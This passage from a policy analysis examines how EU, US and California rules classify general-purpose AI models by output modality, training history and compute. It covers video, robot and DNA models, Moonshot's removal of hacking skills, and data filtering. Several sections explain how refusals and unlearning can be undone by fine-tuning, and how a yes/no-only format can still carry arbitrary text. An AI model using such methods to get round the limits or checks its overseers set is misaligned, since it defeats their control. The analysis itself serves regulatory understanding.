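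| Generate sound effects | Speech of low quality | Yes |
| Play chess or video games | None | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | None | No |

Six of the eight examples meet the test, and the European Commission excludes them only if they can do no more than a narrow set of tasks. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often providers will need the exception. Most large models are probably language models that plainly count as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models at the compute threshold, with another 126 possibly above it. Still, in all eight examples, judging breadth would give the right answer without considering modality.

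The transcription model can produce text without being able to compose it, because the speaker supplies the words and the model only has to recognise them. Adding the input modality to the test would not help, because a voice assistant that writes answers to spoken questions about tax law also turns speech into text, yet has far more abilities than the transcriber. The model that reads text aloud turns text into speech, and there the writer supplies the words.

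The two image examples show that the Commission reads its condition loosely. The test refers to "text-to-image", but a model that sharpens photographs takes a photograph as input and may never receive text. The Commission counts it anyway because it "can generate images". A model that continues a video from its opening seconds, without a written prompt, may therefore also meet the modality condition.

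The music model's sung lyrics count as speech. A model of the same size that composed only instrumental pieces would fail the test, so its provider could initially presume that the rules do not apply. Adding vocals reverses that presumption, though it hardly makes the model more general.

The Commission treats its hypothetical sound-effects model as able to generate language, even though the content of the model's speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. The quality of the speech matters only later, in deciding whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider whose model produces the murmur of a crowd cannot be sure whether the model meets the modality condition.

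For games and weather, modality and breadth lead to the same conclusion, but the modality result depends on how the developer represents the output. Chess players write moves as text, such as "Nf3" for a knight's move, and a developer can train a chess model on written game records to output moves in that form. A rain forecasting model can output a series of radar images. If sharpening a photograph counts as generating an image, predicting the next radar image probably does too. The chess and weather models would then need the exception, as the other six do.

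### Modality in other laws

The EU also uses modality to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria. Besides a model's size, data and compute, the Commission must consider its input and output modalities, the "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality, and specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences.

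The reference to thresholds for each modality seems to allow the Commission to compare a video model with other video models, even if language models are far more capable overall. The annex contains no figures for these thresholds and no method for assessing a model that handles several modalities but leads in only one.

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it applies only to models that are already general-purpose. A chatbot that also reads DNA is a natural candidate for designation. A model that works only with DNA would first have to count as general-purpose, and it would probably fail the July 2025 test because DNA is neither ordinary language nor a picture. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose under the exception for models that fail the test, but would have to show that it has significant generality.

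The United States once had a rule aimed at such models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. Developers had to report the results of safety tests, including whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* marks it as defunct.

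The Commission treats language as a sign that a model is broad, whereas Biden's order treated biological data as a sign that a model could be dangerous despite being narrow. The order's lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological data. A general language model trained with a modest amount of genetic data would still have had the higher threshold.

California has no such special threshold. SB 53 requires developers to disclose output modalities, but its definition of a foundation model does not name any. A model that outputs only protein sequences is covered only if it meets the same conditions as any other frontier model, even though specialised models might contribute to a danger the law names. In AGORA's copy, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon.

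### Video models that solve tasks nobody trained them for

Evidence from Google DeepMind suggests that language is not the only modality that can make a model general, and that the Commission was right to include video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether video generators were becoming general in the way language models had. Developers train both kinds of model on web-scale data to continue the text or video they are given.

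The researchers gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a picture to use as the first frame and a written instruction. Without further training, the model produced an eight-second video, and the researchers checked whether the video solved the task. They made twelve attempts at each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves. The tasks included removing a background, showing how objects float or burn, sorting numbers and fitting shapes into holes. They also measured performance on seven tasks in more detail. In all, they analysed 18,384 videos.

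| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the edges in photographs, on a scale up to 1 | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Marking out separate objects, on a scale up to 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up the right number of animals from a picture | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving mazes on a 5 × 5 grid | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

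Google announced Veo 2 and Veo 3 about half a year apart, so the improvement was fast. The figures overstate how well the model works in practice, because a user with ten videos may not know which one is correct. For the first two tasks, the researchers also scored the best frame, which a user could not identify in advance either.

On a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but scored below chance when it had to reflect or rotate an object. Its performance also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. In one symmetry task, the best prompt succeeded 64 percentage points more often than the worst. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

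Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it. The researchers think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check whether it could also have solved other tasks, they gave the starting images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task on its own, so the video model probably contributed most of the ability on those tasks. A regulator would need similar checks, because the AI Act classifies models and a service may combine several.

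*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites related work in which video models outlined anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later scans. Results like these are a better reason for including video than the Commission's, which was the variety of pictures a model can generate. The experiments suggest that some video models have varied skills, such as recognising objects, predicting how they move and planning a route. These are all visual skills, and nobody has shown that Veo 3 can, for example, draft a contract. The Commission's view that language gives a model the widest range is still sound on this evidence, but the gap between language and video may shrink.

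The analogy test also complicates one of the Commission's examples of a narrow task, filling in a damaged part of an image. Each analogy was a grid of four pictures with one missing, and the model had to fill the gap, which is formally the same task. Repairing a scratch in a photograph takes little reasoning, but correctly filling any gap in any picture, including the blank space under an equation, would take a great deal. The Commission avoids the problem by excluding an image-filling model from the general-purpose category only if the set of tasks it can do competently is narrow.

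### Robots and the format of an action

Robot controllers put out actions, which the Commission's test does not mention. Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 shows why this leaves their status unclear. It takes in camera images and a written command, such as to pick up an object, and puts out movements for a robot arm. The developers encoded each movement as a short string of whole numbers for the change in position, rotation and grip. This let them train an existing model of language and images on movements in the same way as on words.

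RT-2 technically generates text even when it is only moving a robot arm. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also built its model π0 (2024) on a model of language and images, but π0 produces movements as continuous values. Suppose each developer had used more than 10^23 FLOP and restricted its model to controlling robots. Only RT-2 would produce text, though a customer watching the robots might see no difference.

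The Commission could reply that a string of motor settings is not language, since nobody can communicate or reason with it. That is the sensible reading, but it makes the test less mechanical, because someone has to examine what the symbols mean as well as their format. It would also put both controllers outside the presumption, including one that could fold laundry, clear a table, assemble furniture and repair a bicycle. There would be a good case that such a model performs a wide range of distinct tasks, but the provider would have to recognise that itself, or the Commission would have to establish it under the exception.

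RT-2 can also answer questions in words, because its developers kept ordinary image and language data in the training mix. If a company blocked those answers so that the model output only movements, the model would still contain what it had learned from the language data. Whether it "can generate language" would then depend on whether it is judged with or without the block. The Act's definition applies to the model, which favours judging it without the block, at least if a user could easily remove the block.

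### Protein and genome models

A test based on language leaves out models of proteins and DNA, which are among the systems that worry governments most. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, works with the sequence, shape and function of proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the company reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train it. The developers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

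Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, reads and writes DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The Commission's guidelines include a rule of thumb for estimating compute, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of pieces of training data and by six. For Evo 2 this gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

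The result is approximate because the Commission offers the formula for a type of language model with a different architecture, but it is about 22 times both the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and the special threshold in Biden's order. Both Evo 2 and ESM3 would have fallen far below the general American threshold of 10^26. ESM3 came out while the order was in force, and Evo 2 came out a month after its repeal.

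The main misuse concern is that someone could use such a model to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. The Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale both limited their training data for this reason. The Arc Institute left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and toxins from the training set of the small version of ESM3 that it released openly.

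In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using fine-tuned Evo models to write whole genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and researchers hope to use similar ones against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The work also required a laboratory and considerable expertise. But the result makes it hard to argue that a model is harmless because it outputs only DNA sequences.

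Evo 2 outputs the letters A, C, G and T, which a computer stores as text. The Commission counts computer code as text, so someone could argue that DNA sequences count as text too. That argument fits the Commission's wording better than its reasoning. Code can express almost any procedure, while a model trained only on DNA cannot explain a contract or plan a holiday. The Commission would probably conclude that Evo 2 does not generate language.

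The exception for general models that fail the test probably doesn't cover Evo 2 either. Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations, identify features of a genome and write new sequences, but these tasks are all within biology, so treating it as narrow is a fair reading of the AI Act. If the reason for regulating it is the risk of weapons, a rule on biological models, as in Biden's order, would be better than stretching the meaning of "general-purpose". Such a rule would still need to define "primarily", and would also cover a lot of ordinary medical research.

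### Why a limit on format does not limit content

The trouble with robot commands and DNA arises because people can represent anything they can write in another format. A model can draw a page of text as pixels, and another program can read the words back. It can also output the same words as speech, Morse code, or a list of numbers in which 1 stands for A and 2 for B.

A model that can only output "yes" or "no" could still convey a long text. Five answers have 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, enough for the 26 letters, a space and a few punctuation marks, so a 1,000-character message would take 5,000 answers. Collecting them would be slow for a person, but a simple program could do it and assemble the text. A rule that limited a chatbot to yes or no would make it less convenient, but wouldn't necessarily limit what people could learn from it.

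Changing the format does not give a model new abilities, however. A weather model that presents its forecasts as text still can't give legal advice, because it never learned any law. Modality is a clue to generality because of how developers build models today. Written language covers more subjects than any other kind of data, and a model that learns to continue it well picks up many skills. The Commission's claim about language describes this pattern, which could stop holding if developers find other ways to train broad models.

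Format can also affect how well a model performs. When Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro mazes drawn with text characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9 × 9 grids. When they gave it the same mazes as images, it generally struggled. A regulator that tested a model in only one format could therefore underestimate it, and a company could cause this deliberately by choosing the format.

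### Why the Commission uses it anyway

The best argument for modality is that almost anyone can check it. The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies have to work out whether they are providers of general-purpose models. Before training starts, a developer normally decides what kind of output a model will produce. Customers can confirm this by using the product or, usually, by reading the documentation. The test of breadth by Burden and colleagues takes far more work.

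A modality condition is also harder to dispute than one about breadth. The Commission can show that a model generates speech by playing a recording of its output, but a company can deny that its model does a wide range of distinct tasks by disputing what counts as a task. The unclear cases above, such as murmuring crowds and strings of motor settings, are probably rare among models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

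The Commission treats this as a provisional solution. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, says it will keep looking for other criteria that are fairly easy to assess, and may consider benchmarks. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) published six outside studies on how to assess these models, including the one by Burden and colleagues. Until one of those methods is cheap enough for a small company to use, modality is a reasonable way to sort the obvious cases.

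Judging generality by modality is reasonable in this part of EU law partly because mistakes have such minor consequences that the provider of a large transcription model has no strong reason to redesign it to avoid the presumption. But if a ban exempted every model without language output, the developer of a broad robot controller or video model could escape it through the choice of output format, and would have a strong reason to do so.

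## How a model was trained: objective, data, stated purpose and later changes

Training history is, at least in principle, harder to manipulate than modality, because a developer can quickly change the format of a model's answers but needs more training to change what the model has learned. The legal texts draw on four parts of this history, often in a single sentence: the training objective, the breadth of the data, the developer's purpose, and later changes to the model.

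A model's training objective, data, stated purpose and later changes can each vary independently. A developer could use the same next-word prediction objective to train one model on the whole public web and another only on records of chess games. The developer could advertise either model as a general assistant, and a customer could later train either for a different job.

| Text | Objective | Data | Developer's purpose | Later changes |
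|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Self-supervision, only as an example | "A large amount", in the same example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the guidelines add a compute test |
| California SB 53, foundation model | Not mentioned | "A broad data set" | "Designed for generality of output" | Must be adaptable to many tasks |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | "Generally uses self-supervision" | "Broad data" | Not mentioned | Covers abilities that someone could easily add |
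| MIRI agreement, pre-training | Any | Large-scale datasets | Carries almost no weight | Separate definition for training after the first stage |

The wording from President Biden's order is part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reproduces. The definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters. It covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at certain tasks, and the summary of the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar phrase. Executive Order 14409, a 2026 order that includes some of the same tasks, creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

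### How a narrow objective produces broad ability

In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the training data itself. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The nurse put the thermometer under the child's tongue." The training program gives the model everything before the last word, and the model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. If it gives "tongue" a probability of 0.25, the usual measure of its error is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. At 0.5, the error would be 0.69. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of "tongue". Because nobody has to label the text, developers can repeat this over trillions of words.

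Supervised training needs answers supplied separately from the input, such as a typist's transcript of each recording. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and receives a score for the result.

Predicting the next word well on varied text takes many abilities, even though it sounds like one narrow task. Continuing "17 times 6 is" takes arithmetic, and continuing a half-written program takes some grasp of what the program is for. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining, the first large stage of training, as giving models abilities more or less indiscriminately. Later training brings those abilities out in a form people can use.

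A training objective that can produce a general model will produce a narrow one if the data is narrow. Recital 98 of the AI Act does not account for this, because it calls for a large amount of data but not for varied data. The DNA model Evo 2 meets the recital's size threshold and learned by predicting letters of DNA, so a literal reading of the recital makes it a general model, although all its tasks are in biology.

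The binding definition in Article 3(63) avoids this problem because it mentions self-supervision only after the words "including where". A general model therefore qualifies however its developer trained it, and self-supervision alone does not qualify a narrow one. Biden's order was less clear, because "generally uses self-supervision" could mean that each covered model had to rely mostly on self-supervision, or only that such models usually do.

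The MIRI agreement covers supervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning. It defines pre-training as the first optimisation of a model's parameters on large datasets, to learn generalisable patterns before any adaptation to a task or field. A speech transcription model trained only on recordings and transcripts might have no pre-training in this sense, since everything it learns belongs to one task. The agreement's general limit on training would still apply, because its definition of a training run includes any process that optimises a model's parameters.

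### What makes data broad

California's drafters asked for "a broad data set", which deals with the DNA model better than recital 98 does, but they did not say what makes data broad. A bank's email archive comes from a single source but might cover contracts, software faults and holiday plans. Subject matter is a better measure of breadth than the number of sources, because a model can learn about contracts from emails as well as from law books. In its example of a typical language model, the European Commission similarly treats training on a broad range of natural language as a sign of generality, alongside compute and output.

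A short description of the training data can be misleading. Rathi and Radford recall that the developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, and that users could get some basic French out of it. A developer who honestly described the data as English would have missed this ability, which came from a tiny part of the data.

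Developers can also train a model on text generated by another model, which can help them stay under compute limits. That text should still count as broad if it covers law, medicine, history and programming, though a developer might argue that it isn't because it all came from a single model.

California's statute is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. A model that learned entirely by acting in thousands of simulated workplaces, with no collected text, could become very general, but its developer could argue that it had never used a data set. The state could answer that the records of the model's attempts are a data set, and a broad one if the workplaces were varied. That seems the better reading, though the statute does not settle the question.

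The case is mostly hypothetical for now, because developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from broad text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a typical example, in which the Chinese company further trained its existing model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The new model still retains what K3 learned from its original data.

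### A purpose on paper

Of the four definitions, only California's depends on what the developer designed the model to be, and a company could rewrite its plans and product pages without changing the model's parameters.

The duty to publish a model's intended uses is a weak check on this. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the express ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. It does not mention intended uses, though a false list might still breach the publication duty. A company that successfully argued that its model was not a foundation model would not have to publish the list.

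What a developer did during training is better evidence of a model's purpose than what the developer said the model was for. If a company tested its supposed coding model on law and medicine every week, and bought data to improve the scores, it was evidently designing the model for more than code. Outsiders rarely see records of such tests and purchases, so a regulator would usually have to request them.

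The MIRI agreement, by contrast, would treat anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A developer would then gain nothing by rewriting its plans. But a company that had sincerely set out to build a large transcriber would be treated the same as one that had lied about its purpose.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove one ability

A developer who wants to limit what a model can do might start by restricting its training data. Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability this way before releasing the model in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

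Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found two causes, which were security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which fits the first cause better than the second.

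The company removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen.

| Model | Tasks solved |
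|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

In the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the cuts to its hacking skills cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model is still a very capable hacker.

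The experiment is a weak test of data filtering because Moonshot started with K3 and filtered only the data it added later. Whatever K3 had already learned about security stayed in the model. General programming practice may also teach much of what hacking requires, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. The scores cannot distinguish between these two sources of hacking skill.

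Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it did not try to build a narrow model. Other Chinese developers have similar reasons to limit their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. The month before, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, a developer benefits from removing one dangerous ability even if the model can still do almost everything else.

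### Filtering from the start of training

Filtering works much better when developers do it from the beginning. Rathi and Radford trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small are too weak for a useful test of dangerous abilities.

A classifier marked each medical token (a word or part of a word). In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaced them. The researchers compared both with the cruder method of removing whole documents.

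For the largest models, replacing the tokens meant that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about thirtyfold. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of ordinary models. Their scores in biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably fall. The effect grew with model size, though even the largest model had fewer than a thousandth of K3's parameters.

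Filtering training data may remove medical knowledge from a model more easily than hacking skills. Without text about a drug, a model has few ways to learn its dose, but it can still learn most of the programming behind hacking from other data. If that is right, filtering will work better on facts than on skills that a model can assemble from other skills.

A general model would remain general even with a perfect filter of this kind. A chatbot that knows no medicine can still draft contracts, write software and translate, so it would meet the AI Act's criterion of competently performing a wide range of tasks. Its training data would also still be broad in California's sense. To build a narrow language model, a developer would have to keep data on one subject and leave out nearly everything else, and GPT-2's French suggests that even small amounts of leftover data can matter.

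### How removed abilities return

Cheaper ways to restrict a model after pretraining tend to hide abilities without removing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that training a model to refuse requests often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Someone with access to the weights can undo the refusal training through fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples.

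"Unlearning" methods are meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites studies in which the knowledge came back after hostile fine-tuning, and even harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. In other studies, rephrasing the question was enough to recover the knowledge.

Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data is harder to restore, because the model never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on data filtered to remove material on biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Earlier methods of protecting finished models had withstood only dozens or hundreds of examples. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

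These results make recovery more expensive without ruling it out. By the Commission's rule of thumb for compute, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is about one eight-thousandth of the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. An attacker with more text and a larger budget could keep going. A filtered model can also look up the missing material if it has a search tool, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

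Labelling is the main practical obstacle. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that good labels are hard to get for an entire pretraining corpus, and proposes steering selected knowledge into particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete those parameters afterwards. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a poor classifier can still work if it errs towards removing too much and the developer does extra pretraining.

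When a developer claims to have made a model narrow, a regulator should therefore ask when the restriction was added. If it was added after pretraining, the model probably still has the restricted abilities. If the developer filtered the training data from the start, the claim is more credible, but the regulator should still test the model after some fine-tuning and with any tools its users will have.

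### A narrow product on a general model

Most companies that want a narrow product adapt a general model, as the maker of the app that writes letters to landlords did, rather than train one from scratch. The AI Act deals with such products through a separate definition. Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system must be based on a general-purpose AI model and be able to serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems.

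The letter-writing app meets only the first condition, because it refuses any request other than writing letters. It is an ordinary AI system and counts as narrow for this purpose. The model inside it is still general-purpose, because the app's refusals do not change what the model can do.

Responsibility is normally split in the same way, but the Commission's guidelines cover several arrangements:

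| Arrangement | Who answers for the model | Who answers for the app |
|---|---|---|
| A developer supplies its model to the app company in the EU | The developer | The app company |
| The developer builds the app itself | The developer | The developer |
| The developer supplies the model outside the EU, and the app company brings the app to the EU | The developer | The app company |
| The same, but the developer has clearly ruled out any use in the EU | The app company | The app company |

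The last arrangement could surprise a small business. Even if its app only writes letters, the business would be responsible for the documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content for a general model that another company trained. It would have great difficulty summarising data it had never seen. Before selling in the EU, such a business should check whether the model's licence excludes the EU.

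### When a modifier becomes a provider

The app company may also fine-tune the model on examples of good letters. The Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

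Suppose the app uses the chatbot model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the model has 50 billion parameters and learned from 6.7 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (6.7 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is about 6.7 × 10^23. The app company fine-tunes the model on 200,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens, which takes

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

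This is about 1/22,000 of the amount that would make the company a provider of the model. To become one, it would need about 4.4 billion letters. The chatbot's developer therefore remains responsible for the model, and the app company is responsible only for the app.

If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. This is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for one with systemic risk. In the example, the substitute is one-twentieth of the real figure, but training on the letters still uses far less compute than that. A company that plans much heavier training has a good reason to ask the developer for the original compute.

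A company whose modification crosses the line has limited duties in most cases. It must document its own modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects modifiers to become providers under this test only in exceptional circumstances, and acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold at present. The test's weakness is that compute measures the size of a modification better than its effect. *Deep Ignorance* cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought out hidden abilities. Someone who removed a model's refusals this way could greatly change its risks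 while staying far below the one-third threshold.

As Orrick notes, the final guidelines say explicitly that the test doesn't apply to the original developer. Anything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run is treated as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are one model in the EU, although K3.1 Pro solves 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks and K3 solved 33.3%. If another company had done the same extra training, it might have become the provider of a modified model. Moonshot would still have to keep its documentation current and, if the model counts as a systemic-risk model, reassess the risks continuously. California addresses a developer's own changes more directly by requiring frontier developers to publish a new transparency report before releasing a substantially modified version.

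A company could also cross the one-third threshold by making a general model narrower. Suppose it used 10^24 FLOP to turn the chatbot model into a transcriber that could do nothing else. The result would no longer be a general-purpose model, so the company should have no duties as the provider of one. But it would have to show that the other abilities were gone, not just hidden, and the evidence on fine-tuning and unlearning suggests this would be difficult.

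In California, the maker of the letter-writing app would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute to train the model. The app maker's 3 × 10^19 operations are a tiny fraction of the required 10^26, and the wording gives little reason to add the operations someone else used to train the original model.

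## Compute: where a threshold stands in for generality

The calculation for the letter-writing app used the European Commission's rule of thumb for training compute,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

### Estimating training compute

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If the developer puts the same text through the model several times, every pass counts toward D. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

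A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

With 1 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 9 × 10^22. The larger model is at about seven times the EU's threshold of 10^23, and the smaller one is just below it. To reach 10^26 with this much data, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

A model with few parameters can still exceed the compute threshold if it is trained on enough data. The Commission lists a language model with only 600 million parameters that exceeds the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The billion-parameter model in the example above falls below the threshold. Using the one billion parameters in recital 98 of the AI Act as the cutoff instead would reverse both results.

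The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of theirs. If a model with a trillion parameters uses an eighth of them for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who put all trillion parameters into the formula would get 9 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the correct figure.

Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the figure would be 6.5 × 10^22, and the model would fall below the threshold.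 The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error if providers document their assumptions, so those assumptions can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it.

### Three uses of a threshold

Legislators and officials use compute for different purposes, and the same number can have very different effects depending on what else the definition requires.

| Threshold | Text | Other conditions | Effect of exceeding it |
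|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Commission's draft guidelines, April 2025 | Generates text or images | Would have indicated a general-purpose model |
| 10^23 | Commission's guidelines, July 2025 | Generates language, images or video | Indicates a general-purpose model |
| 10^23 | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| 10^24 | MIRI agreement | None, though the treaty body can authorise exceptions | Prohibition |
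| 10^25 | EU AI Act | General-purpose model | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^25 | Sanders-Casar proposal | None for the pause | Pause in development |
| 10^26 | California SB 53, and New York's final RAISE Act | Foundation model | Classification as a frontier model |
| 10^26 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | None | Compulsory federal testing |

The European Commission's guidelines treat compute as a sign of generality. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick shows, and raised it after a public consultation. Universities and research nonprofits turned out to have trained several of the small models it had used as reference points, and only for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the AI Act was meant for. So the threshold reflects how much compute companies typically use to train a small language model, rather than marking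 a point at which models become general.

California applies its compute threshold only to models that are general enough to count as foundation models. The EU likewise applies its compute threshold for systemic risk only to general-purpose models. Both use compute to separate the most advanced general models from the rest.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's approach is the only one of the three that uses compute alone, regardless of whether a model is narrow. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the count includes both integer and floating-point operations.

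### Large models with one purpose

The DNA model Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 are specialised, but each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, which puts both over the MIRI agreement's limit. Evo 2 would need about 45 times its compute to reach 10^26, and ESM3 about 93 times. A 10^24 threshold is therefore already over-inclusive in practice, but whether a 10^26 threshold becomes so depends on what companies build next.

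Driving software could reach 10^26 operations. Carmakers rarely publish their training compute, but the hardware formula shows how much hardware they would need. A carmaker with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. Recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on next, could also reach it, because large platforms collect new training data every second. Weather models seem less likely to, because detailed records of the atmosphere go back only decades.

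The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the carmaker to put its driving model through a programme that tests for loss of control, deceptive "scheming" and weaponisation risks. Some of this testing would be useful for a car. But the bill's opening section justifies the testing by AI's advance toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", and driving software is not advancing in that direction.

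The sponsors could reply that narrow systems can cause some of the harms they list, which include threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of economic competition. A very large recommendation model might well contribute to the second. They could add that a generality condition would bring back the argument about what counts as a task. This reply has some force when the threshold triggers testing, but it would be weaker if the same threshold triggered a ban, because the carmaker could not avoid the ban by passing a test.

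### Efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, for example with better data or better model designs. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would take

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

two years later. Continuing the calculation shows how a model of constant ability would slip under one threshold after another:

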